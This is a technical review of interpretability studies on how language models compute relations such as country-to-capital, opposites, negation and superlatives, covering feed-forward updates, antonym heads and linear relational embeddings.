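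Part of the effect could come from removing what the six replaced layers would otherwise have added, for example if the late layers normally strengthen the repetition of "China". The direction of the vector also matters, at least for capitalization. On prompts that called for a capitalized colour, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was 41% when intact and 4.5% with the top third of its feed-forward layers removed. Adding the capitalization vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it instead lowered accuracy to zero.

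In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the transplant worked about as well for capitalization but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The researchers chose the layers by hand for each model, so they may have missed the best ones, or GPT-J may find capital cities in a less general way. Either way, the strongest causal evidence for capital cities comes from one 2019 model.

The mechanism can be present even when the output doesn't show it. When a prompt asks for the capital of Poland without giving an example, GPT-2 Medium starts a full sentence with "The". But "Poland" is still the top token decoded from several layers near the end, as if the next step were to apply the relation. Putting the vector for capitals into the late layers raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

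### Recalling an answer and copying one

If late feed-forward layers supply answers that the prompt doesn't contain, removing them should do little harm when the prompt does contain the answer. Merullo and colleagues tested this with questions about the colours of listed objects. In one version, the example answer was "Silver", so the model had to change "brown" in the list to "Brown". In the other, the example answer was "silver", so the model could copy "brown" unchanged.

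The researchers removed feed-forward layers starting from the top of the model. Removing the last 24 of BLOOM's 70 layers lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to change the word, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word. They describe this as a contrast between recall from training and retrieval from the prompt. That overstates the role of recall, because the model only has to recall that "brown" has a capitalized form.

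The capitals task, which involves real facts, showed the same contrast in all six models. In the copying version, the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. GPT-2 Medium ranked "Warsaw" first from layer 16, three layers earlier than without that statement, and never went through a "Poland" stage. However, the copying version is also much easier, and performance on an easy task may hold up better when a model is damaged, whatever the mechanism.

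In a newer study, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a milder contrast in OLMo-2 7B between answering from memory and answering from the prompt. To suppress memorized text, they edited the feed-forward weights in layers 23 to 25 of 32, removing the directions that matter for only a few inputs and keeping those that matter for many. Afterwards the model kept 74–86% of its accuracy on questions answered from memory, and 93–99% when a source in the prompt contained the answer. Even within factual recall, relations differed in how much they depended on the removed directions. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries and their largest cities hardly changed.

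### Relations with one answer for each word

Fixed updates can't suit every relation. If the same vector $v$ took both "Balzac" and "Hugo" exactly to "French", then

$$x_{\text{Balzac}} + v = x_{\text{Hugo}} + v$$

and the two names would need identical vectors. A relation with several right answers has the opposite problem, because one sum can't land on all of them. Merullo and colleagues therefore decoded GPT-2 Medium's states on six further tasks, three of them one-to-one.

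| Relation | Example | One-to-one? | Accuracy | Operand rises before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name → nationality | Balzac → French | no | 73.2% | no |
| Country → language | Argentina → Spanish | no | 71.2% | no |
| Animal → category | anaconda → snake | no | 30.4% | no |
| Noun → plural | album → albums | yes | 51.6% | only sometimes |
| Verb → third person | become → becomes | yes | 22.4% | yes |
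| Adjective → "un-" form | able → unable | yes | 12.0% | yes |

The model did best on two relations where the pattern was absent, so it must have another way to answer those questions. The pattern was present on the "un-" task, where the model was right only 12% of the time, so its presence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Some of the errors on that task may have been reasonable opposites without the prefix, since the question asked for "the opposite".

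Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations. The mixed result for plurals weakens that conclusion, and so does the lack of a transplant experiment for these six relations, where the only evidence is decoded tokens. The "un-" task is also an easy kind of opposite for a fixed vector, because it only goes from the plain adjective to the prefixed one. None of the tasks included pairs such as "small" and "big".

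### Whether attention finds the answer first

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed a different role for feed-forward layers in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In their account, early feed-forward layers add many facts about the operand at its position before any of them is needed, a process they call *subject enrichment*. Attention heads then pick out the fact that matches the relation and carry it to the last position.

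Several experiments support this account. At layer 40, close to half of the top 50 decoded tokens at the operand's last position were words associated with the operand, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for the film character Iron Man. Removing ten early feed-forward layers lowered that share by about 88%, while removing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Blocking the prompt's last position from reading the operand in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the relation words, which mattered in earlier layers, cut it by 35–45%.

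Geva and colleagues also looked for layers whose output, decoded by itself, had the final answer as its top token. At least one attention layer qualified for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the operand's state, so the attention layers did more than copy it from there.

The two accounts disagree about whether, on a particular prompt, the attention heads send "Poland" or "Warsaw" to the last position. But a model could use both methods. Merullo and colleagues suggest that when the model can't enrich the operand, the heads copy it unchanged and a feed-forward layer has to apply the relation afterwards. Nobody has shown that this determines which method a model uses.

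In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues found both routes in a single attention head. Head 8 in layer 9 attends mostly to the country and copies it to the last position. Its OV matrix also maps countries to capitals, even when the input is the country's embedding, unprocessed by earlier layers. The capital overtakes the country only after the feed-forward layer in layer 10, so the head partly applies the relation and the feed-forward layer completes it.

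Their results also suggest that feed-forward layers matter more often than the 31.3% figure indicates. When Lv and colleagues decoded the output of layer 10's feed-forward layer alone, neither the country nor the capital had any noticeable probability, and the output was nearly at right angles to both words' output vectors. Geva and colleagues' method would have missed this layer, even though adding its output to the residual stream changed which word was more probable.

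*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes another overlap, in which some heads raise the score of the right answer both when they read from the operand and when they read from the relation words. This is partly because information about the operand has already spread to the relation words. A head that reads from "plays the sport of" may therefore also pick up information about Michael Jordan.

### What builds up at the last token

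Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, criticize the enrichment account for neglecting the relation. They collected 200 typical answers for each relation and measured what share of the top 50 tokens decoded at the last position were among them. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking feed-forward layers at that position reduced the share much more than blocking attention did. One would expect this if feed-forward layers were raising the scores of all capitals at once, as in the table of invented logits.

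They also used patching to show that the last relation token matters far more than any other position, but this result is weaker than it appears for two reasons. First, the last relation token in their prompts is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so restoring a state there affects the output most directly. Second, they corrupted the relation words with random noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate such peaks.

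Their editing experiments give better evidence of what these layers contain. An earlier method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing a feed-forward layer at the operand's last token. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also output that he played for Shanghai Shenhua. Liu and colleagues instead changed the feed-forward layer at layer 36, using the state at the last token. This preserved 79% of the other facts about the same operand, compared with 41% for ROME.

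The new method had the reverse problem. Unless the researchers added a constraint to protect other operands, an edit to one person's native language tended to change other people's too. Only 35% of the related facts passed the test for this without the constraint, compared with 69% with it and 76% for ROME. So an edit at the operand's position spreads to other relations, and one at the last position spreads to other operands. This fits a model that stores much of its information about an operand in earlier feed-forward layers and applies relations in later ones, though Hase and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such inferences.

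### When vector arithmetic works in larger models

The fixed update for capitals resembles the difference between two word vectors, such as Warsaw − Poland. Feucht and colleagues studied when such differences are consistent in the 32-layer Llama-2-7b. They concluded that a hidden state holds several kinds of information about a word, and that arithmetic on one kind works better once the others are removed.

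The large improvement on capitals described earlier came from a matrix built from *concept induction heads*, which copy a word's meaning. A second version, built from *token induction heads*, which copy a word's exact form, did better on changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Its accuracy on these was around 80%, compared with 30% for raw states, according to the project page. Plural nouns worked in both versions, perhaps because a plural changes the meaning as well as the spelling. Verb forms like "searches" worked only in the token version.

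These matrices could use all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, but accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest, which justifies calling the results a *concept subspace* and a *token subspace*. They did not expect opposites to work in either subspace, because the relation is symmetric.

On the project page, they speculate that late feed-forward layers have learned to work inside the concept subspace. Concept induction heads would bring the meaning of "Poland" to the last position in a clean form, and a feed-forward layer would then add the offset from country to capital. This would connect their findings with those from GPT-2 Medium, but they haven't tested it.

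Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, looked for similar arithmetic in six models with up to 32 billion parameters, using prompts with five examples. They reduced the hidden states to 30 main directions. Along each direction, they tried to predict the position of the answer from those of the operand and the separator before the answer:

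$$\text{answer} \approx \alpha \cdot \text{operand} + \beta \cdot \text{separator} + \gamma$$

For antonyms, the best three fits explained between 86% and 97% of the variance, depending on the model. With shuffled answers, they explained about 1%. The fit was poor in early layers and better in late ones.

This isn't strong evidence that models apply antonymy by addition. The model predicts the answer at the separator, so the state there may already contain the answer, however the model computed it. The best directions might also track something simpler, such as how far along the list an example is, and shuffling the answers would destroy that relationship too. Lee and Vijayan did show that the directions affect the answers. Strengthening the top three at the last token in five middle layers changed nearly every answer in three older models, while strengthening the worst three changed at most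 25%. In the newer Gemma 3 27B, the top three changed 70% and 72% of answers on two tasks but only 9% on the third. However, they ran this test on sports, capitals and products, not antonyms, and a changed answer shows only that the intervention disturbed the model.

Better evidence on antonyms comes from tasks with two steps. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) prompted Llama 3 3B with examples that turn an English word into the Spanish word for its opposite, such as "bogus" into "auténtico". In nearly every correct case, the logit lens showed the English opposite, "authentic", at intermediate layers before the Spanish word replaced it. The X pattern seen with a single relation thus became a sequence of the input word, its English opposite and the Spanish answer.

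Other two-step tasks left no such trace. When the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director almost never appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 12 tasks and found that the intermediate word was less visible in tasks where a single fixed offset led more reliably from the input's embedding to the answer's output vector ($r^2 = 0.65$). Four other models gave similar results. A model may therefore skip the intermediate step when a direct one is available, and there is apparently no good direct step from an English word to its Spanish opposite. However, the appearance of "authentic" doesn't show how the model got there from "bogus".

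## Attention heads that turn a word into its opposite

Late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Medium can turn many countries into their capitals by adding the same vector to each. A matrix can turn words into their opposites, which no single vector can do, and every attention head contains a matrix.

### Why one offset cannot produce opposites

Suppose that adding a vector $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and also turned "cold" into "hot":

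$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}, \qquad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so v = 0. The two words would then need identical vectors.

To turn "hot" into "cold", a model only has to give "cold" a higher logit than "hot", not reach the exact vector for "cold". But a fixed offset can't meet even this standard for both words if each word's state starts out giving that word the higher logit. Suppose the state for "hot" gives "hot" a logit 4 points higher than "cold", and the state for "cold" does the reverse. Ignoring normalization, the offset changes the logit of "hot" minus the logit of "cold" by the same amount in both states, so it can't reverse both gaps.

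A matrix can do both. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, mentions a definition of antonyms as words that share all their relevant properties but one. Following that idea, let the first coordinate stand for the shared topic, temperature, and the second for the end of the scale, so that hot = (3, 1) and cold = (3, −1). The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

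keeps the first coordinate and flips the second. It turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", and applying it twice gives back the original word.

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. In the example, the topic direction has an eigenvalue of +1 and the direction from one end of the scale to the other has −1. The same is true of any matrix that swaps two words exactly:

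$$M(\text{hot} + \text{cold}) = \text{hot} + \text{cold}, \qquad M(\text{hot} - \text{cold}) = -(\text{hot} - \text{cold})$$

Turning a word's representation into that of its opposite keeps the part the two words share and reverses the sign of the part that differs. If a single head does this, its OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, should have some clearly negative eigenvalues.

Models have at least one axis of this kind. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that a single direction mostly captures sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Opposites in general need many such axes, because pairs such as "hot" and "cold" don't differ in sentiment. In their work on neurons, Arora and colleagues traced antonym prompts in several languages and found no single "antonym" feature that was active on all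 of them. They did find neurons for the scale on which a word and its opposite lie, but only in the middle layers.

### Finding antonym heads in the weights

Because the OV matrix is fixed after training, a researcher can test whether it turns words into their opposites without running any prompts. A 2024 search did this for every head in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, using 54 pairs of opposites such as "true" and "false". It passed each of the 108 words through the model's first layer, then through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head scored a point each time a word's opposite got the highest logit among the 108.

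On visual inspection, 11 of the 13 models had *antonym heads*. The best one in Pythia-1B, head 1 in layer 9 of 16, gave the intended opposite for just over 60% of the words, compared with less than 1% for random guessing, though it only had to pick from 108 words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud", which the list paired with "quiet". In Pythia-2.8B, head 3 in layer 15 of 32 raised the opposite's score and lowered the input word's. Both heads are in the middle third of their models.

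Larger models tended to have higher-scoring heads, but the largest models in the Pythia and GPT-2 families scored lower than the next-largest. This could mean that the largest models divide the task among several heads.

The two models without antonym heads were Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Their top-scoring heads seemed to be *category-induction heads*, which raise every word in the same category as the input. One in Pythia-1B maps "north" to "north", "south", "east" and "west". The toy vectors make the difference clear. If each word's vector also serves as its output vector, a word's score is the product of the matching coordinates, added up:

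| Type of head (toy example) | Output for "hot" | Score of "hot" | Score of "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: keeps both coordinates | (3, 1) | 10 | 8 |
| Category induction: drops the second | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Antonym: flips the second | (3, −1) | 8 | 10 |
| Suppression: flips both | (−3, −1) | −10 | −8 |

The category-induction head narrows the answer to temperature words but doesn't distinguish between them. The suppression head scores "cold" higher than "hot", but both scores are negative, so an unrelated word with a score of 0 would rank above them.

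### What the negative eigenvalues mean

In almost all of the models, the largest eigenvalues of the top-scoring head were negative, with imaginary parts close to zero. (A large imaginary part would mean that the matrix rotates vectors.) In Pythia-1B's antonym head, these eigenvalues had magnitudes close to 1, so the head reverses vectors along these directions with little change in their length, as in the toy example. The eigenvalues looked different in a random sample of heads and in Pythia-1B's category-induction head.

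Negative eigenvalues are not enough to identify an antonym head, because the suppression head in the table has them too. They support the idea of a flipped axis only together with the word scores. Using eigenvalues to compare a head's input and output also treats words as if they were represented the same way in both, but antonym heads seem to convert words from the model's input form to its output form as well as turning them into their opposites.

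This conversion may be why a more direct test was inconclusive. In that test, the researcher behind the search tried to isolate and manipulate the directions with large negative eigenvalues. In an informal check, opposites seemed to have reversed signs along these directions more often than along randomly chosen eigenvectors of the same head.

An ablation test gave better evidence that the heads matter. The researcher gave the four models with the highest-scoring heads a list with one pair of opposites per line ("true false", "hot cold", "tall short") and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. In two of the models, removing the head with the highest antonym score did the most harm to predictions of the second word in each pair. In the other two, removing a different head did more harm. That head might detect from earlier lines that the list consists of opposites, as function-vector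 heads would, but nobody tested this. The test also used the same words as the search, so it doesn't show that the heads work on new words.

### Antonym heads in larger models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied a similar method to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They ranked each answer against the whole vocabulary. They counted a head as an antonym head if the opposite was among its top 10 tokens for at least 15% of about 90 pairs. For the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary, they used the top 25.

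By this standard, every model had antonym heads, from five in Llama 3.1 8B to 15 in Pythia 12B and Phi-2. The best head covered 37% of the pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 62% in Llama 3.1 70B. Five of the models also had up to four heads that lower the opposite's score instead of raising it. Random matrices with similar statistics almost never passed the threshold for any relation.

The weights also predicted the heads' outputs on actual text. When the models processed short sentences containing the words, a head's antonym score from its weights correlated with the score from its output at 0.85 to 0.91 in the five models with reported results. Heads for the 20 relations were mostly in the middle and upper layers. This may be partly due to the method, which, like the logit lens, is weaker in earlier layers.

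These correlations don't show whether a model needs its antonym heads to answer a prompt. Elhelo and Geva tested this kind of dependence for 13 relations by removing the relevant heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing 19 heads for capitals lowered accuracy from 89% to 22%, while removing random heads did not lower it. Antonyms weren't among the 13 relations, so the causal evidence for antonym heads still comes from the ablations in smaller models.

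The name "antonym head" may also describe only part of what such a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text and found that their behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head, which earlier work had found to measure the width of a line of text, also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words.

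Luger and colleagues also found induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match a word with its opposite rather than with an earlier copy of itself. In a related head that matches rhymes, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, did all the flexible matching, and the OV circuit only copied. If the heads that match opposites work the same way, a search through OV matrices would miss them.

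### Reversing the sentiment of a sentence

Antonym heads can map a word directly to its opposite, but the circuits researchers have traced for other kinds of reversal also rely on feed-forward layers. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which the model should complete with a word like "bad". They worked mainly with GPT-2, whose 12 layers they number from 0.

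Head 5 in layer 7 brings the label "Negative" to the last token, and two other heads, in layers 9 and 10, bring information about "good". Feed-forward layers 8 and 9 then raise the negative word relative to the positive one. But two more heads in layer 10 read "good" and make the model more likely to repeat it, which partly counteracts the reversal. The 24-layer Pythia-410M and the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar competition, but attention seemed to contribute more to the reversal in both.

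Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of the label by multiplying what head 5 in layer 7 reads from it. When GPT-2 had to rewrite whole sentences from film reviews, this raised the share with reversed sentiment from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of rewording changed by less than 10%. On the short prompts, multiplying what one of the repeating heads reads from "good" by a negative number also made the model favour the negative word. This fits the single axis that Tigges and colleagues found, since changing the sign of a vector on that axis turns positive into negative. But the short-prompt test only compared the scores of two words, so suppressing "good" could have been enough to produce the result.

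This circuit may not compute opposites in the strict sense. The test pairs combined positive and negative adjectives, so the target didn't have to be the opposite of the original word. The model could succeed by making negative words more likely in general, because the label indicates a negative word. An antonym head's task is harder, since it has to produce "cold" for "hot" and "short" for "tall".

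### Opposite truth values and "not"

Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, tested GPT-2 Small (12 layers) on prompts such as "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is". The correct answer, "false", isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

Several heads in layers 7 to 11, again numbered from 0, read "true" and lower its logit. When Saraipour and Zhang decoded the output of head 7 in layer 10, "true" was among the lowest-ranked tokens. After the next feed-forward layer, both "true" and "false" were among the highest-ranked. They conclude that the heads suppress the stated value and the feed-forward layers then raise its opposite. A circuit of five heads and four feed-forward layers recovered about 85% of the model's performance. Some of the same heads reduce performance on prompts that describe the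 two statements as matching, and removing head 7 in layer 10 improved it.

A general preference for "false" could explain part of the result more simply. The model reliably answered "false" when the prompt contained "true", but it often repeated "false" when the prompt contained "false". With only two plausible answers, suppressing one also leads the model to give the other, even if no component represents them as opposites. The suppressing heads mattered less in three of the four larger models that Saraipour and Zhang tested, although feed-forward layers remained important in those three.

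Suppression seems to play a smaller part when larger models process the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could complete this by lowering the scores of words for amphibians, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of words like "mammal". In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, early attention layers move information about "not" to the word it negates, where a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then brings the combined meaning to the last token. For example, its output for "not gas" decodes to "solid".

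To compare the two possibilities, Zhou and colleagues had another language model label the decoded tokens from layers 10 to 18. In over 80% of the examples, at least one layer raised a word related to the negated phrase, and in over 30%, at least one layer lowered a word related to the original concept. Both counts used the same low threshold of one related word among the ten highest or lowest tokens. Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 then raised the final answer.

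Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 50.5% of the negated prompts. Attention heads from around layer 17 onwards promoted words merely associated with the topic, which led to errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". When the researchers stopped late attention layers from attending to most of the prompt, accuracy rose to 67.8%.

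## Superlatives and other word forms as linear maps

A single matrix inside an attention head can turn a word into its opposite. Turning "tall" into "tallest" involves many heads and feed-forward layers, and much of their computation is nonlinear. Still, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that one matrix and one offset can approximate nearly the whole computation.

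### Fitting a matrix to a relation

Their main model was the 28-layer GPT-J. Take the prompt "The superlative form of tall is". Let $s$ be the state at "tall" after layer $\ell$, and let $o$ be the state at "is" after the last layer, which gives "tallest" the highest score. Hernandez and colleagues treat the final state as a function of the operand's state and the surrounding text $c$:

$$o = F(s, c)$$

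$F$ stands for everything the model does between the two states. To approximate it, they calculate its *Jacobian*, the matrix $\partial F/\partial s$. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in $o$ changes when one number in $s$ changes slightly. GPT-J's states have 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has almost 17 million entries. Near a known operand $s_i$, a function is roughly a straight line with that slope:

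$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_i, c) + W_i (s - s_i) = W_i s + b_i, \qquad b_i = F(s_i, c) - W_i s_i$$

Suppose each vector is a single number, and an operand of 2 gives an output of 10 with a slope of 3 at that point. The offset is then 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. If a second operand, 4, gives 18 with a slope of 5, its offset is 18 − 5 × 4 = −2. The average slope is 4 and the average offset is 1, so the predicted output for a new operand of 3 is 4 × 3 + 1 = 13.

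Hernandez and colleagues average over eight operands in the same way. When they calculate the slope for one of them, they put the other seven word pairs in front of the prompt as examples, which makes the model more likely to give the right kind of answer. The result is a *linear relational embedding*, or LRE:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is the average Jacobian, $b$ is the average offset, and $\beta$ is a number that increases the slope. It is needed because $W$ gets the direction of change about right but underestimates its size. For four relations they checked, switching from one operand to another changed the final state 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which rescales vectors as they pass through the model. In GPT-J they set $\beta$ to 2.25 for every relation.

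The name "linear relational embedding" comes from Paccanaro and Hinton, who proposed around 2001 that a network could represent each relation as a matrix. They trained their matrices, whereas Hernandez and colleagues derive theirs from an existing model.

### How well the matrix works

An LRE could give the right answers without having much to do with how the model gets them, so there are two tests. *Faithfulness* is the share of new operands for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token:

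$$\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t$$

where $D$ turns a final state into a score for each token $t$.

*Causality* runs the map backwards. Suppose the researcher wants GPT-J to give "oldest" as the superlative of "tall". Let $o$ be the final state for "tall" and $o'$ the final state for "old". If the LRE describes the model's computation well, inverting it should show how to change the operand's state:

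$$\tilde{s} = s + W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

The edit succeeds if the model's top token changes to the new answer's token. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would magnify the noise in the weak ones. One such edit made GPT-J give "walked" as the past tense of "close".

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. Faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of them. The results for GPT-J include:

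| Relation | Layer of the operand's state (of 28) | Directions kept in the inverse | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 10 | 121 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb → past tense | 11 | 182 | 95% | 97% |
| Adjective → superlative | 10 | 143 | 93% | 99% |
| Country → capital | 3 | 68 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective → antonym | 8 | 243 | 69% | 86% |
| Company → chief executive | 6 | 173 | 6% | 31% |

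Superlatives and comparatives are thus among the most linear relations in the set. Faithfulness for superlatives was 93% when the prompt was a statement and 92% when it was a question, so the wording made little difference. Antonyms did worse, although a matrix can in principle swap two words. They may do worse because many words have several good opposites. If "big" and "large" have nearly equal scores as opposites of "small", a small error in the approximation can change which one comes first.

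The superlative dataset contains only 80 adjectives, and these figures cover only the 70 or so that GPT-J answers correctly. The tests also compare only the first token of each answer. The 79 different superlatives have 77 different first tokens, so at most three of them can start with "most". The result therefore applies almost entirely to forms like "tallest" rather than "most expensive".

At layer 10, just over a third of the way through GPT-J, the *operand's* state can be mapped to the answer, but this is not where the model represents "superlative". The relation is in $W$ and $b$, which come from running the later layers on a prompt that asks for superlatives. The LREs worked about as well when Hernandez and colleagues took operand states from prompts that contained only the operand, so the state at "tall" doesn't have to contain any information about which relation the prompt will ask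 for.

GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure on this relation. No linear method the researchers tried got above 6% on it at any layer. The linear methods generally did badly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly in one layer, so it may need several layers to find the right one. The relations ranked similarly in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.71 with GPT-J's ranking.

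### Why the offset alone falls short

Hernandez and colleagues also tried a translation, $s + b$, to test whether the matrix was necessary. Here $b$ is the average difference between answer and operand states over the eight examples, as in the word arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues. Both this translation and decoding the operand's state unchanged were less faithful than the LRE for all four types of relation. Applying the LRE method to the operand's initial embedding also worked poorly, which suggests that the early layers add information that the map depends on.

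This may be compatible with the additive updates that turn verbs into their past tense in GPT-2 Medium, because those updates act late, at the last position, where the operand is already in a form that the model could output. A translation from layer 10 has to convert an intermediate state into an output state as well as change the word's form. One vector could be enough to change the form but not to convert the state.

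### The drop in later layers

Faithfulness also depends on which layer the operand's state comes from. For the relation between athletes and their sports, faithfulness was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fell sharply. Other relations showed a similar pattern.

Hernandez and colleagues propose a *mode switch* to explain this. A state has to hold information about the current word and also predict the next one. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after "Messi" is "plays", so the model doesn't need "soccer" for its prediction at that position. They suggest that in the later layers, the model erases information about Messi to make room for the prediction.

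As a check, they removed the relation from the prompt and left only a list, so that the sport was the next word to predict: "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi". The drop disappeared, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

The control fits the hypothesis, but the result would probably have been the same if the hypothesis were false. In the list, the model predicts the answer at the operand's last token, so $s$ and $o$ come from the same position. The later the layer $s$ is taken from, the more similar it is to $o$, and in the last layer the two are identical. In late layers, a linear map therefore barely has to change $s$ to produce $o$.

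The original drop may also have occurred because attention heads had already carried the information about Messi to the end of the prompt by layer 17. Changing the state at "Messi" after that would barely affect the output, so the Jacobian would shrink towards zero and the LRE would give much the same answer for every athlete, even if "soccer" were still present in the state.

Hernandez and colleagues describe a related problem with their causality test, whose scores fall at earlier layers than faithfulness scores do. The test edits the operand's state in only one layer, and later positions may already have read the original operand from earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layers in the table for the best causality, so decoding a superlative linearly may also be possible from layers after layer 10.

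An LRE can also show what an operand's state contains when the model's output is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as the claim that England's capital is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The relation's LRE, applied to the last mention of the operand, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The model had evidently retrieved "London" at the word "England" before repeating "Oslo".

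### Word forms without an offset

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested how much the offset contributes to an LRE by comparing the full LRE with the matrix alone, $Ws$. The tests used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and took operand states from layers 3 to 9 of GPT-J.

| Relations | Matrix and offset | Matrix alone |
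|---|---|---|
| 14 changes of word form | 95% | 90% |
| Other relations | 61% | 40% |

For word forms, the offset adds little, and adding an offset to the operand's state without the matrix did not reproduce the forms. The matrix must do more than attach a regular ending, because it also turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women".

Xia and Kalita repeated the test on Llama-7b, because GPT-J is unusual in running each layer's attention heads and feed-forward network in parallel. The results were similar. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Llama-7b scored 56% with the matrix alone and 68% with both the matrix and the offset. For the typical colours of things, it scored 19% with the matrix alone, 45% with the offset alone and 70% with both.

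This contrast makes sense if the offset supplies the type of answer and the matrix supplies what is specific to the operand. There are only a few common colours, so an offset that raises the scores of all of them already helps. Every adjective has its own superlative, so the answer has to keep most of the operand's meaning.

The study adds less about superlatives than its subject suggests, because its averages don't separate them from other word forms. Preprocessing problems also kept comparatives and gradable antonyms out of the tests. The 90% figure may be too high, since faithfulness compares single tokens and a bare stem can count as a match if the tokenizer splits the answer at that point. In Xia and Kalita's counts, the matrix's top token for nouns in "-ness" was a bare stem in 35 of 48 cases and the full correct form in only 7. For plurals, it was the full form in all 42 cases. Xia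 and Kalita did not test causality, so the evidence that GPT-J uses such a map for superlatives comes from Hernandez and colleagues' edits.

### Predicting which relations are linear

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that capitals fit a linear map and chief executives do not mainly because of the operand's state, rather than the relation. If the state at "France" already strongly favours "Paris", a linear map can easily extract it.

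They tested this by measuring how prominent each answer was before the prompt named any relation. They put an entity into the neutral phrase "{} is known for" and used Jacobians from eight entities of the same type to turn the entity's state into a ranking of tokens. This *entity lens*, a variant of the Jacobian lens, uses no information about the relation. They then found the rank of the model's own answer, such as "Paris".

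Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank predicted the faithfulness of the LREs with a correlation of 0.74. Neither the frequency of the answer tokens nor the number of operands that share an answer explained this correlation. It was positive in all seven models, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo. However, the ordinary logit lens did about as well as the entity lens or better in GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, so the entity lens isn't always needed.

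The prediction is worst when there are very few or very many possible answers. An LRE for the gender associated with a name can be faithful even though nobody is "known for" their gender, because there are only two possible answers. For a person's father or mother, where many answers are possible, the LREs failed more often than the lens predicted.

Rohweder and colleagues also combined the offset from the LRE for capitals with the matrix from the LRE for largest cities, and tested the hybrid on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It gave the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original LRE for capitals did. The offset alone gave no correct capitals. The offset therefore determined which relation the LRE applied, and the matrix supplied the information about the country.

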